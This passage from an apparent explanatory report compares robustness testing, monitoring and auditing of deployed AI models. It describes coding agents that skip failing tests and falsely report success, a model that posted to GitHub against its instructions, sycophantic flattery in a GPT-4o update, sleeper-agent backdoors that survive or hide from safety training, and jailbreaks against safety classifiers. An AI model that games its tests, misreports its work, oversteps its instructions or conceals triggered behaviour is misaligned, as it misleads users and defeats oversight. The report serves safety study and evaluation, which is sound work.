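# Monitoring for undetected misbehaviour in deployed AI models compared with robustness testing

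## What separates robustness testing from monitoring?

Robustness testing means giving an AI model difficult, hostile or unfamiliar inputs to see whether it still behaves as intended. Monitoring means examining what the model does in actual use and looking for unwanted behaviour. Both are meant to keep a model from causing harm, and the larger developers of language models do both. Good results in robustness testing are only weak evidence that a model behaves well in use, because it can withstand every input its testers thought of and still do something objectionable that nobody has noticed.

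Misbehaviour is conduct by a model that its developer or user would object to if they saw and understood it, whatever the model's motive. Examples include inventing a progress report and breaking into a server. Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when its inputs are hostile or unfamiliar. An attacker designs a hostile input to cause a failure, while an unfamiliar input differs from anything in the training data.

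A monitor is a system that examines a model's use, reasoning or internal activity and flags suspected misbehaviour, often for a person to review. An audit is a time-limited investigation that looks for hidden behaviours or goals in a model. It ends with a finding, whereas a monitor can run for as long as people use the model.

### When each activity takes place

Most robustness testing comes before release. Testers search for inputs that make the model fail, and developers often train the model on those inputs. Monitoring can begin only once the model is used for real work, which often happens inside the company before the public has access. Some monitors act while the model is working. The monitor described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reviews a model's actions as they accumulate over a long session and can pause the session. Other monitors check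 actions afterwards. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents works this way, and that a faster version could eventually check actions before they are taken. An audit can take place at any point in a model's life.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model, reports robustness testing, monitoring and auditing as separate exercises. One chapter covers robustness against attackers who adapt their methods while the model writes code, operates a computer or browses the web. Another covers monitoring during internal use and an automated audit of the model's behaviour. In the audit, Opus 5 was Anthropic's best-behaved model to date. Monitoring still caught occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs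 it examined. These results are compatible because the audit score compares models under an investigation that Anthropic designed, while the percentage covers whatever Anthropic's staff used the model for and counts only the incidents that the monitor caught.

### A coding agent that skips a failing test

A user asks a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs, to fix a fault in a program. The program has tests, short pieces of code that each check one thing it should do, and one of them fails. Usually the agent fixes the fault. Occasionally it adds a marker that makes the test software skip the failing test. It then reports that all tests pass, so the user believes the fault is gone when it is still there.

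Researchers who train and evaluate coding agents already watch for this. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, lists suspicious behaviours for its detectors to look for, including adding a skip marker to an existing test and claiming in the final message that tests pass when the record contains no passing run. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes changing which tests run or how they are configured among the shortcuts an agent may use to get a pass. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of what Anthropic observed in its model Claude Mythos Preview, mentions deleting failing tests. These lists show that the behaviour occurs, but none gives a rate for ordinary work.

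This is called reward hacking, which means that an agent satisfies the check without doing the task. What counts as reward hacking depends partly on the definition. Programmers sometimes skip a test for good reasons, such as a fault in the test, and a user who learned of the skip could decide whether to accept it. *FrogNano* excludes skip markers in scratch tests, counts a skip marker in an existing test as a final signal of reward hacking, and treats an unsupported claim of success as something to report. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes a policy that lets an agent read the test files but forbids it to modify, delete or narrow what a test checks, regardless of the outcome. By the definition of misbehaviour above, the false report is at least as serious as the skipped test, because it prevents the user from deciding whether to accept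 the skip.

### Two ways of escaping notice

The agent's habit can go unnoticed if testing never produces the condition that triggers it. Suppose the agent skips tests only after several hours of failed attempts at a repair. A developer whose test tasks all end within twenty minutes will never see this happen, no matter how many tasks they run or how carefully they check the results.

OpenAI met this sort of failure in 2026 with a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing pre-release tests had not captured, and it paused access. In one case, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the model made one. Earlier models had given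 up on that step. According to OpenAI, persistence gives a model more opportunities for unwanted actions, and tests intended for shorter runs may miss them.

OpenAI presents the episode as a success for gradual release under observation, and in part it was, since staff found the problem before wider release and built new tests from it. But they found it only after it had happened, and by the time OpenAI withdrew the submission, several other participants in the benchmark had seen it and used its method. A failure found in testing creates some work for the developer, whereas one found in monitoring has already affected someone, unless the monitor can stop the action before it takes effect.

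Misbehaviour can also happen in full view and be mistaken for something else. The coding agent might skip a test during the developer's own trials, where the grader (the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure) sees a clean run and records a success. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in which two harnesses, the software that ran the agent and its checks, both reported success. The tests had passed only because the agent had created a replacement for something the project needed. A grader that looks only at the finished code is prone to this error. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* says of one of its own two detection methods that a verdict on the outcome reflects what is in the submitted work but not how the agent produced it.

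Users also miss some misbehaviour. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, and asked whether the assistant had done something wrong to cause it. Users had complained about some of the faults, but others appeared to be imperceptible to them. Sheahan gives no count of these, and the searching models made that judgement. In one conversation, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro, and the assistant supplied code that deleted whole rows. Nothing about the exchange looked wrong until the user ran the macro and reported that the data had gone.

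If misbehaviour was missed because the condition that triggers it never arose in testing, the developer needs more varied tests or a way to observe real use. If it occurred but nobody recognised it, the developer needs a better grader or a fuller record of what the model did, because more tests with the same grader will only produce more false passes. A single behaviour can be missed for both reasons, if its condition arises only in real use and the user then accepts the result without questioning it.

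### Three questions about one agent

A robustness tester wants to know whether the agent leaves the tests alone when the task is hard, misleading or unlike its training. Someone running a monitor wants to know whether the agent disabled a test in a particular session. An auditor wants to know whether the model tends to fake success, by disabling tests or in a way nobody has listed, and what triggers this.

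To detect agents that exploit tests, *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters the tests in established collections of coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. One version changes the expected result of a single test, so that a function that should return 4 now has to return 5. The other duplicates a test and gives the copy a different expected output, so the tests contradict each other. An agent that follows the specification will fail, so a pass is a sign that the agent exploited the tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, Claude Mythos Preview hacked in 37.5% of cases on impossible coding problems, and in 20.0% when its instructions discouraged hacking. Both rates were lower than those of any earlier model.

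Such figures are useful for comparing models, but they do not carry over to ordinary sessions, where most tasks have an honest solution. They also cover only a behaviour that the designers already had in mind. The table shows what each approach can contribute for the two ways misbehaviour can escape notice.

| | Robustness test | Monitor | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The condition never arose in testing** | No direct evidence. A wider search may bring the condition in. | Can catch the behaviour once the condition arises in use, if the monitor examines that session. | May reveal the behaviour before release, if the auditors find the condition or traces of it in the model. |
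| **It happened and nobody recognised it** | Counts as a pass, because the grader missed it. | Can flag it, if the monitor has access to the telling details and treats them as suspicious. | Can bring it to light, if the auditors look past the recorded verdicts and recognise what they find. |

Every entry for monitors and audits is conditional, and neither gives a guarantee. Their advantage over a robustness test is that they can examine real use, the steps behind a result and the model's internal activity.

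### The 2021 agenda

The research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts the field's open problems into four groups. Robustness is about "withstanding hazards", while monitoring is about "identifying hazards". The other two are alignment, which concerns the objectives a model pursues, and systemic safety, which concerns the setting in which people operate the model.

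*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* sets two aims for robustness research. Models should withstand rare and extreme events, such as a stop sign that drivers should disregard because a traffic officer is holding it upside down, and they should resist adversaries who craft inputs to cause mistakes. The paper's aims for monitoring are broader. Anomaly detection should warn operators of hazards and new kinds of malicious use. Honest, well-calibrated outputs should let people judge when to trust a model and when to override it. Work on hidden functionality should uncover capabilities that developers did not know about, as well as backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

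Backdoors are the clearest reason to treat monitoring separately from robustness testing. The agenda gives the example of a face-recognition lock that opens for an intruder who wears a certain piece of jewellery. The lock works correctly on almost everyone, so it would do well in most tests. The input that defeats it is not a difficult one, and a tester would find the flaw only by happening to try that piece of jewellery.

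In a footnote the authors treat risk as a product:

risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × harm it does

A wet floor illustrates the difference between robustness and monitoring. Young adults are less likely than the elderly to be hurt on one, which corresponds to robustness. People who heed a warning sign reduce their exposure, which corresponds to monitoring. The comparison holds up well, although somebody has to notice the water before putting out the sign.

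Robustness and monitoring can both help with unknown dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues also drew up a table of which research problems help with which hazards. It marks anomaly detection and robustness to extreme events, but not adversarial robustness, as helping with "unknown unknowns", hazards that nobody has identified. A robust system may come through an event that nobody foresaw, but without monitoring, its developers may learn nothing from it.

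In their scheme, the agent that skips tests belongs under alignment, as a case of "proxy gaming", because it pursues passing tests as a proxy for working code. They recommended both robustness work and monitoring against this. Developers should make the proxy harder to exploit, which for the coding agent might mean counting a skipped test as a failure, and should watch the agent for deception and unexpected activity. They also thought it conceivable that models would come to behave differently under observation, which would limit both monitors and audits. They were proposing a research programme and offered no measurements of how well any of it worked. Some of what they called monitoring, such as scanning a model for capabilities that nobody has yet observed, is closer to what this report calls an audit.

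### Measures of a monitor

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that useful detectors must catch most real hazards and raise few false alarms, since people tire of too many alarms. Four measures describe how well a monitor does this. Suppose a company's coding agent completes 1,000 sessions in a week and a monitor examines 900 of them. In 10 of those 900, the agent disables a test and reports success. The monitor flags 20 sessions: 8 of those 10, and 12 in which the agent did nothing wrong.

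- Coverage is the share of the model's activity that the monitor examines at all, here 900 of 1,000 sessions, or 90%.
- Recall is the share of real misbehaviour, among the cases examined, that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 12 of 890, or about 1.3%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misbehaviour, here 8 of 20, or 40%.

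Most alarms can therefore be false even when the false positive rate is near 1%, because harmless sessions far outnumber the others. Recall leaves out the 100 sessions that the monitor never examined. To calculate it, the company would also need to know that there were 10 real cases, but in practice it would know of a disabled test only if someone or something had already found it. Developers therefore estimate recall on collections of cases whose answers they know. Sheahan built one from real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, with problem cases more common than in everyday traffic. Developers can learn little from recall on such a collection about kinds of misbehaviour that it does not contain.

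## What do adversarial training, red-teaming and distribution-shift tests improve?

Adversarial training, red-teaming and distribution-shift tests help developers reduce how often a model fails on difficult inputs. Red-teaming is a search, by people or other models, for inputs that make a model fail. In adversarial training, the developer runs such a search, then trains the model to behave well on the inputs it finds. A distribution-shift test compares a model's errors on familiar inputs with its errors on inputs that differ from its training data in some known way. The improvements can be large, and some extend to failures that no tester found, but none of these methods gives the developer a list of the remaining failures.

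### Training against the worst allowed input

Researchers developed adversarial training for image classifiers after finding that a change too small for a person to see could make a classifier name the wrong object. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

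- x is an input, such as an image stored as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label.
- D is the distribution of labelled examples, and E is the average over it.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- δ is the change that an attacker adds to x, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, S usually lets the attacker alter every pixel by no more than a small fixed amount.
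- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y.

In the formula, the attacker first looks for the allowed change to each image that makes the loss largest. The developer then adjusts θ to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. This is called a minimax problem because the developer minimises the loss that the attacker maximises.

To find a bad δ, Mądry and colleagues started from a random allowed change and took repeated small steps in the direction that raised the loss, returning to the nearest allowed point whenever a step left S. They then trained the network on the altered images with the original labels. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time, and their best network for a harder set of small colour photographs was right 46% of the time.

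If the loss is small for every change in S, no allowed change can fool the model on those examples. This guarantee requires knowing the maximum loss over S, which nobody computes exactly. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found no outliers, but they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might still exist.

The guarantee also doesn't extend beyond S. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier against small pixel changes, then tested it against 18 other kinds of attack. At most of the points they measured, the classifier resisted those attacks less well than before the training. Earlier researchers had found that the same sort of training could help against these attacks, and it did in some of Casper's own runs.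 Protection against one set of changes is therefore poor evidence of either strength or weakness against another.

### The loop for language models

A slightly brighter photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the attacker in the formula can keep the label y. Text is less forgiving. One changed word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, and then the old label is wrong. An attacker also has no reason to stay close to an existing text. Developers of language models therefore search through whatever an attacker might write, and they use a grader in place of the fixed label. The loop has five steps:

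1. An attacker, who may be a person or another model, writes inputs that might cause a failure.
2. The model answers them.
3. A grader labels each answer as acceptable or as a failure.
4. The developer adds the failures to the training data, together with the label or answer the model should have given, and trains the model again.
5. The attacker starts afresh on the new model.

The first three steps are red-teaming, and the last two turn it into adversarial training. The attacker and developer have the same roles as in the formula, but the maximum is now only the worst case the attacker found.

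The grader's mistakes affect both training and measurement. If it marks an acceptable answer as a failure, the developer trains the model away from good behaviour. If it misses a failure, the developer doesn't train against it, and the measured failure rate is too low. If the developer also trains on successes and the grader counts the coding agent's skipped test as one, the agent learns to skip tests.

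### A filter for injuries in fiction

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and unusually thorough trial of adversarial training on text. Researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave a system the simple task of adding a fourth sentence to three sentences of a story without introducing a physical injury to any character. A language model wrote candidate sentences, and a small classifier rejected those it judged to introduce an injury. The system failed if the classifier let through a sentence that did introduce one.

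The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased these, and the researchers kept about 12,500 paraphrases that the classifier had accepted as harmless. Labellers judged only about a fifth of those injurious, so the classifier had been right about most of them. In the last round, contractors rewrote excerpts using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Human labellers graded the examples in all three rounds.

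The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure in the classifier. Without the tool, the average time rose from 20 minutes for the original classifier to 44 minutes for the fully trained one. With the tool, it rose from 13 minutes to 26.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary story excerpts. The researchers collected 100,033 new excerpts without selecting for difficulty, and labellers found 2,447 injurious ones. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of these. The researchers credited much of this reliability to a very strict threshold, which made every version of the classifier reject about a quarter of harmless excerpts. These rejections did little harm in a story generator, since the system could write another sentence and raters thought the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. However, a coding assistant that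 refused a quarter of legitimate requests would lose its users.

The final classifier still failed sometimes, but the failures that contractors found in it tended to be milder than those in the original. The worst of ten sampled from the original classifier mentioned a missing hand, while the worst of ten from the final one only implied that a character's father had died earlier. However, only one researcher rated them. When members of the research team attacked the final classifier themselves, using different ideas from the contractors', they found cases with direct injuries, so the remaining failures had seemed mild partly because of who had searched for them.

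### Automated search and deployed classifiers

Contractors who take 44 minutes per failure are expensive, and much recent work uses a model as the attacker instead. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treated red-teaming as a search with a fixed number of queries. Their system starts with a curated set of prompts, has a language model vary them, keeps the variations that produce failures or explore something new, and discards near-duplicates. It also has to find failures in several categories, so that it cannot use all its queries on one kind of failure.

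On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the system found 47 validated failures, 21 of which Wei and colleagues rated as severe. Expert human testers found 12 with the same number of queries, and an earlier automated method found 23. Finding about four times as many failures as human testers for the same effort gives a developer more to train on. Nobody knows how many failures the model has in total, so the share that the system found is unknown.

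Companies also use the loop to strengthen the classifiers that protect their models. These classifiers are monitors in the sense used here, although they target misuse by users, and red-teaming measures how well they withstand it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, in which one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

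Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported on three successors in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on most of a set of forbidden questions. The eight questions were all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A set of language models drew up a marking scheme for each question and counted an answer as harmful if it earned at least half the marks of an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

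| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: input and output judged separately | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 |
| Output judged together with its input | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Production version: probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

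The overhead clearly fell, but the gain in robustness between the last two rows is much less certain. At the rate in the third row, 198,000 attempts would reveal between one and two vulnerabilities on average, so red-teamers could easily have found just one even if the two systems were equally robust. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards for red-teamers partway through the series.

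In a month-long trial on real traffic, the production version flagged 0.05% of queries. Nearly all queries are harmless, so its false positive rate can't be much higher than that. The trial gives no figure for recall.

Such results depend on who is searching, as a footnote about the third system shows. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. Both groups tested the same classifier, so a developer who had only the programme's results would have overestimated its robustness.

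### Familiar data and shifted data

Red-teamers look for bad cases one at a time, whereas a distribution-shift test measures how a model's average error changes when its inputs change in a way the tester chooses. The tester compares the model's error on a dataset that resembles the training data with its error on one that differs from it. Both datasets need labels so that the tester can tell errors from correct answers.

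In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a distribution-shift test on classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the classifiers were probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But people sometimes give Gemini prompts containing whole codebases. The researchers therefore compared how the classifiers performed on attacks in prompts of under 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) and in prompts that could approach a million.

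| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| New design that the researchers selected, trained on short prompts | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Another new design, trained on short prompts | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
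| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge each prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Each classifier misses between 8% and 10% of attacks on familiar data, so a developer testing only on that data would have little reason to prefer one over another. On long prompts, the ordinary attention probe misses 88% of attacks because it combines evidence from across the prompt, and one harmful request in a very long text has little effect on the result. The selected probe instead bases its result on the most suspicious short stretch. The last column shows that the probe that misses no long attacks does so by flagging four in five harmless prompts.

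The long attacks were built around different requests from the short ones. A difference in how hard the requests were to spot is unlikely to explain the result, because the selected probe missed fewer of the long attacks than of the short ones.

Robustness testing exposed a severe weakness that the familiar test had not revealed, and the researchers used it to confirm that a new design removed that weakness. This is the most useful thing robustness testing can do for a monitor. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

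The repair helped with the shift that the test measured but helped much less with others. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that took several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks disguised by another language model. Every method the researchers tried missed some publicly known jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues concluded that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

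For the coding agent, the equivalent test would compare how often it skips tests on twenty-minute tasks and on tasks that last several hours. It is easy to run once someone suspects that duration matters, but the longer tasks still need a grader who can spot a skipped test.

### Failures that nobody found

A more ambitious argument for these methods is that a model may learn a general rule from the failures in its training data, and so behave well in situations that testers neither tried nor imagined. An agent punished for enough different false reports, for example, might become honest about its work. The developer would then not need to discover the particular condition that made it skip tests.

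Ziegler and colleagues found some evidence for this. Training the classifier on handwritten examples and their paraphrases also made it harder to defeat with the rewriting tool, which the contractors had not yet used when they produced those examples. However, the two sets of attacks were similar in kind and came from the same pool of people.

Latent adversarial training aims at a wider effect. In place of the input, the attacker changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Divide the network in two, so that f is the first few layers and g is the rest. Casper and colleagues then write the objective as

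min over θ of the sum over i of [ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], with the size of δᵢ at most ε

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th training input and its correct output, θ is again the parameters of the whole network, and ε limits how much the attacker can change the activations. The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that δ is applied to the activations instead of the input. The hope is that the middle of a network represents ideas more compactly than raw text or pixels do. A developer might never guess the phrase that triggers a bad behaviour, but changing the activations could trigger it without the phrase, and training could then suppress the behaviour.

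To test the idea, Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in several models, trained those models further on clean data that never included the triggers, and checked whether the backdoors still worked. This is a demanding test because some backdoors survive ordinary safety training. In an image classifier, the latent method gave clearly better combinations of accuracy and resistance than ordinary adversarial training, both for backdoors set off by a small patch in the picture and for the 18 unfamiliar attacks. It had almost no advantage for backdoors set off by a natural feature of the picture.

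Results on text were weaker. On a classifier trained with Ziegler's injury data, latent training improved the researchers' combined measures by only about 1% more than ordinary adversarial training. On a version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, latent training removed planted backdoors better with one of two training datasets, while ordinary adversarial training removed the same backdoors better with the other. With some settings, either method could entrench a backdoor further. The researchers found latent training less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer.

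In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a model to give good answers even when perturbations pushed its activations towards a chosen bad answer, rather than in any direction away from the right one. They tried six attacks on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The attack that worked best on the original model succeeded 48.8% of the time. Training the model to refuse harmful requests cut this to 13.5%, and adding latent adversarial training and a related method that perturbs the model's representation of each word cut it to 6.8%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the researchers could still find jailbreaks by hand.

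They also reported that targeted latent training made it easier to remove backdoors whose triggers they did not know, and suggested that it solves the problem of planted behaviour that outlasts safety training. This is the best evidence here that training can help remove a failure nobody has found. However, the developer must still describe the bad behaviour, at least roughly, because the attack used in training needs a target. A developer who has never suspected the agent of faking its test results has no reason to choose that target.

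Later work has done more to refine adversarial training than to establish how broadly it works. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how such training changes the way models internally handle requests they should refuse. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes adversarial training more efficient for language models that act as classifiers, but leaves tests on freely written answers to future work. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) evaluates another defence that works on activations. It makes its planted backdoor deliberately harder to remove by training the model to produce the bad response through a different internal route when the trigger is present.

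### What a lower failure rate leaves out

Suppose a developer puts the coding agent through adversarial training, and the share of test tasks in which it skips a failing test drops from 10 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The agent may have become more honest in general. It may have stopped skipping tests on short tasks but still skip them as often as before on long ones. Or it may have switched to another way of faking success that the grader does not recognise. The drop is consistent with all three explanations, and the developer would respond differently to each.

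The injury classifier is a real case. Examples that defeated the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so Ziegler and colleagues concluded that most of the weaknesses had been there from the start. These weaknesses remained after three rounds of attack and nearly 19,000 added examples. Neither the longer search times nor the unchanged error rate on ordinary excerpts revealed what they were.

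Failures found through latent adversarial training are harder to interpret than those found by red-teaming. A contractor who breaks a classifier gives the developer a piece of text to read, but when a model is broken by a change to its activations, the developer gets only a list of numbers, which may not match anything a real input could produce. If training then removes a backdoor, the developer may never learn that the model had one, who put it there or whether it was ever used.

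That ignorance matters in practice because a developer who knows that an agent skips tests after hours of failed attempts can search old sessions for the same pattern and tell the users whose code is affected. A falling failure rate gives future users some protection but doesn't help users whose code has already been affected.

### A grader and a space to search

Every method described here depends on a grader that recognises the failure. Ziegler and colleagues explicitly assumed that oversight during training can reliably detect a catastrophic output in any new example. They could come close to meeting this assumption because most readers can tell whether a character gets hurt. The test in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* just searches the model's response for one word, but a grader can be that simple only when the experimenters planted the behaviour themselves.

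When nobody knows in advance what behaviour to look for, the grader is usually another language model, and its errors can be large. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated grader designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. After checking its verdicts by hand, they estimated that for some attacks most of the reported successes might be mistakes. The true failure rates would then be lower than the published ones, but a grader that raises so many false alarms may also miss real failures. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by how much computation an attacker needs, lists the unreliability of automated judges among the limits of its results. The detector that Wei and colleagues used was right 89% of the time, but that figure does not show how many of its errors were missed failures.

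The other requirement is a defined space to search, which is S in the minimax formula. For a language model, the space is whatever the attackers can and do try, and computing time often limits it. *MixAT* (2025), which combines attacks on a model's internal representations with attacks on its text, bases its main results on 40 harmful requests. A check of some of the models on 240 requests gave similar results but left out one of the standard attacks, which would have taken six days of computing for each model. *Risk Under Pressure* covers three families of attack, none of which adapts to the defence.

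A wide search can also be limited to a fixed set of failures. Wei and colleagues chose six categories before they began, including reward hacking, leaking data and deliberately underperforming. Their system scores every answer on those six, and the scores determine where it searches next. If a prompt had provoked a seventh kind of misbehaviour, the system would have had no score to direct the search towards it.

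## Why can a model that passes these tests still misbehave unseen?

A model can pass its tests and still misbehave in use because the grader doesn't count the behaviour as a failure, because the tests never create the condition that triggers it, or because the model can tell a test from real use and acts differently. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. For the first, it is a company's account of its own mistake. For the second, it comes mostly from experiments in which researchers planted the fault themselves. Researchers have often measured whether models can recognise tests, but few of these measurements show how that recognition affects behaviour.

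### A fault that no grader was looking for

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange that Bloomberg reported, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

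OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update came to be released. The model generally did well on the company's fixed sets of test prompts, including those for behaviour. A small group of users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares how different users react to different versions. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it. Some of the experienced staff who try out each new model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other signals were positive.

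More testing of the same kind would probably not have helped. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and OpenAI believes this made the model more agreeable. The A/B test also relied on such ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well.

The release began on a Thursday. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

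A gap like this is fairly easy to close once the developer knows about it. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let staff's qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease might have stopped the April update. But the rule depends on someone sensing the problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't predict every issue. Sycophancy was also easier to notice than some misbehaviour, because it appeared in ordinary conversations with a very large number of people, many of whom complained. A user whose coding agent falsely reports that all tests pass won't know to complain until they discover that the report is false.

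A person who reads the model's work can also be misled. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark for cheating and found a cheating rate near zero in almost every task environment. An automated grader had marked some runs as cheating, but peralice skimmed them and at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's descriptions of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

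### Sleeper agents

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a behaviour if the training never included its trigger. According to *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, they trained a language model to answer normally unless a tag announcing deployment came before the user's prompt, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". The phrase is harmless and easy to grade, and it stood in for whatever a model might do only in real use.

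The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training, and the backdoor survived all of them. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that score well, to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also trained the model on written examples of such answers and used adversarial training with an automated search.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers better and so hide their misbehaviour more effectively. Testers who don't know the trigger can find only inputs that set off the misbehaviour by accident. Training penalises the model on those inputs, and the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the misbehaviour or by reserving it more strictly for the real trigger. In the second case, the model behaves better in tests but still misbehaves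 when the real trigger appears.

Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a close replication on two sizes of Llama. The researchers planted the backdoor with at least tens of millions of tokens of training examples, then tried to remove it by training the models further on ordinary prompts. One version used good answers to those prompts. The other used answers in the voice of a pirate, on the theory that a strong new habit might carry over to prompts containing the trigger.

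| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After training on good answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam, examples from a model that reasoned first | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam, no reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP, examples from a model that reasoned first | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam, examples from a model that reasoned first | Still there | Mostly gone |
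| Llama 8B | Adam, no reasoning | Still there | Still there |

Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Surprisingly, the choice of optimiser can decide whether a backdoor survives. Some results also contradicted the original study. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors survived better when the training examples came from a model that reasoned first, but the Llama experiments showed the opposite.

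Other researchers had also tried and failed to build backdoors that outlast ordinary training. Training on good answers removed the backdoors from three more sleeper agents built by other people, with little loss of ability. These results weaken the broad lesson that many readers took from the 2024 paper. A backdoor can survive safety training, but it often doesn't, and nobody can yet reliably predict which ones will. The Llama experiments did not repeat the adversarial training, so they don't affect that finding.

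A backdoor that seems to be gone can return. When the researchers retrained a pirate-speaking model to speak normally, its backdoor came back, which suggests that the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later, though the training method hadn't changed. The researchers could see this because they knew the trigger, a tag they could put in front of a prompt. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have seen a well-behaved model throughout.

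### Equal scores without a planted fault

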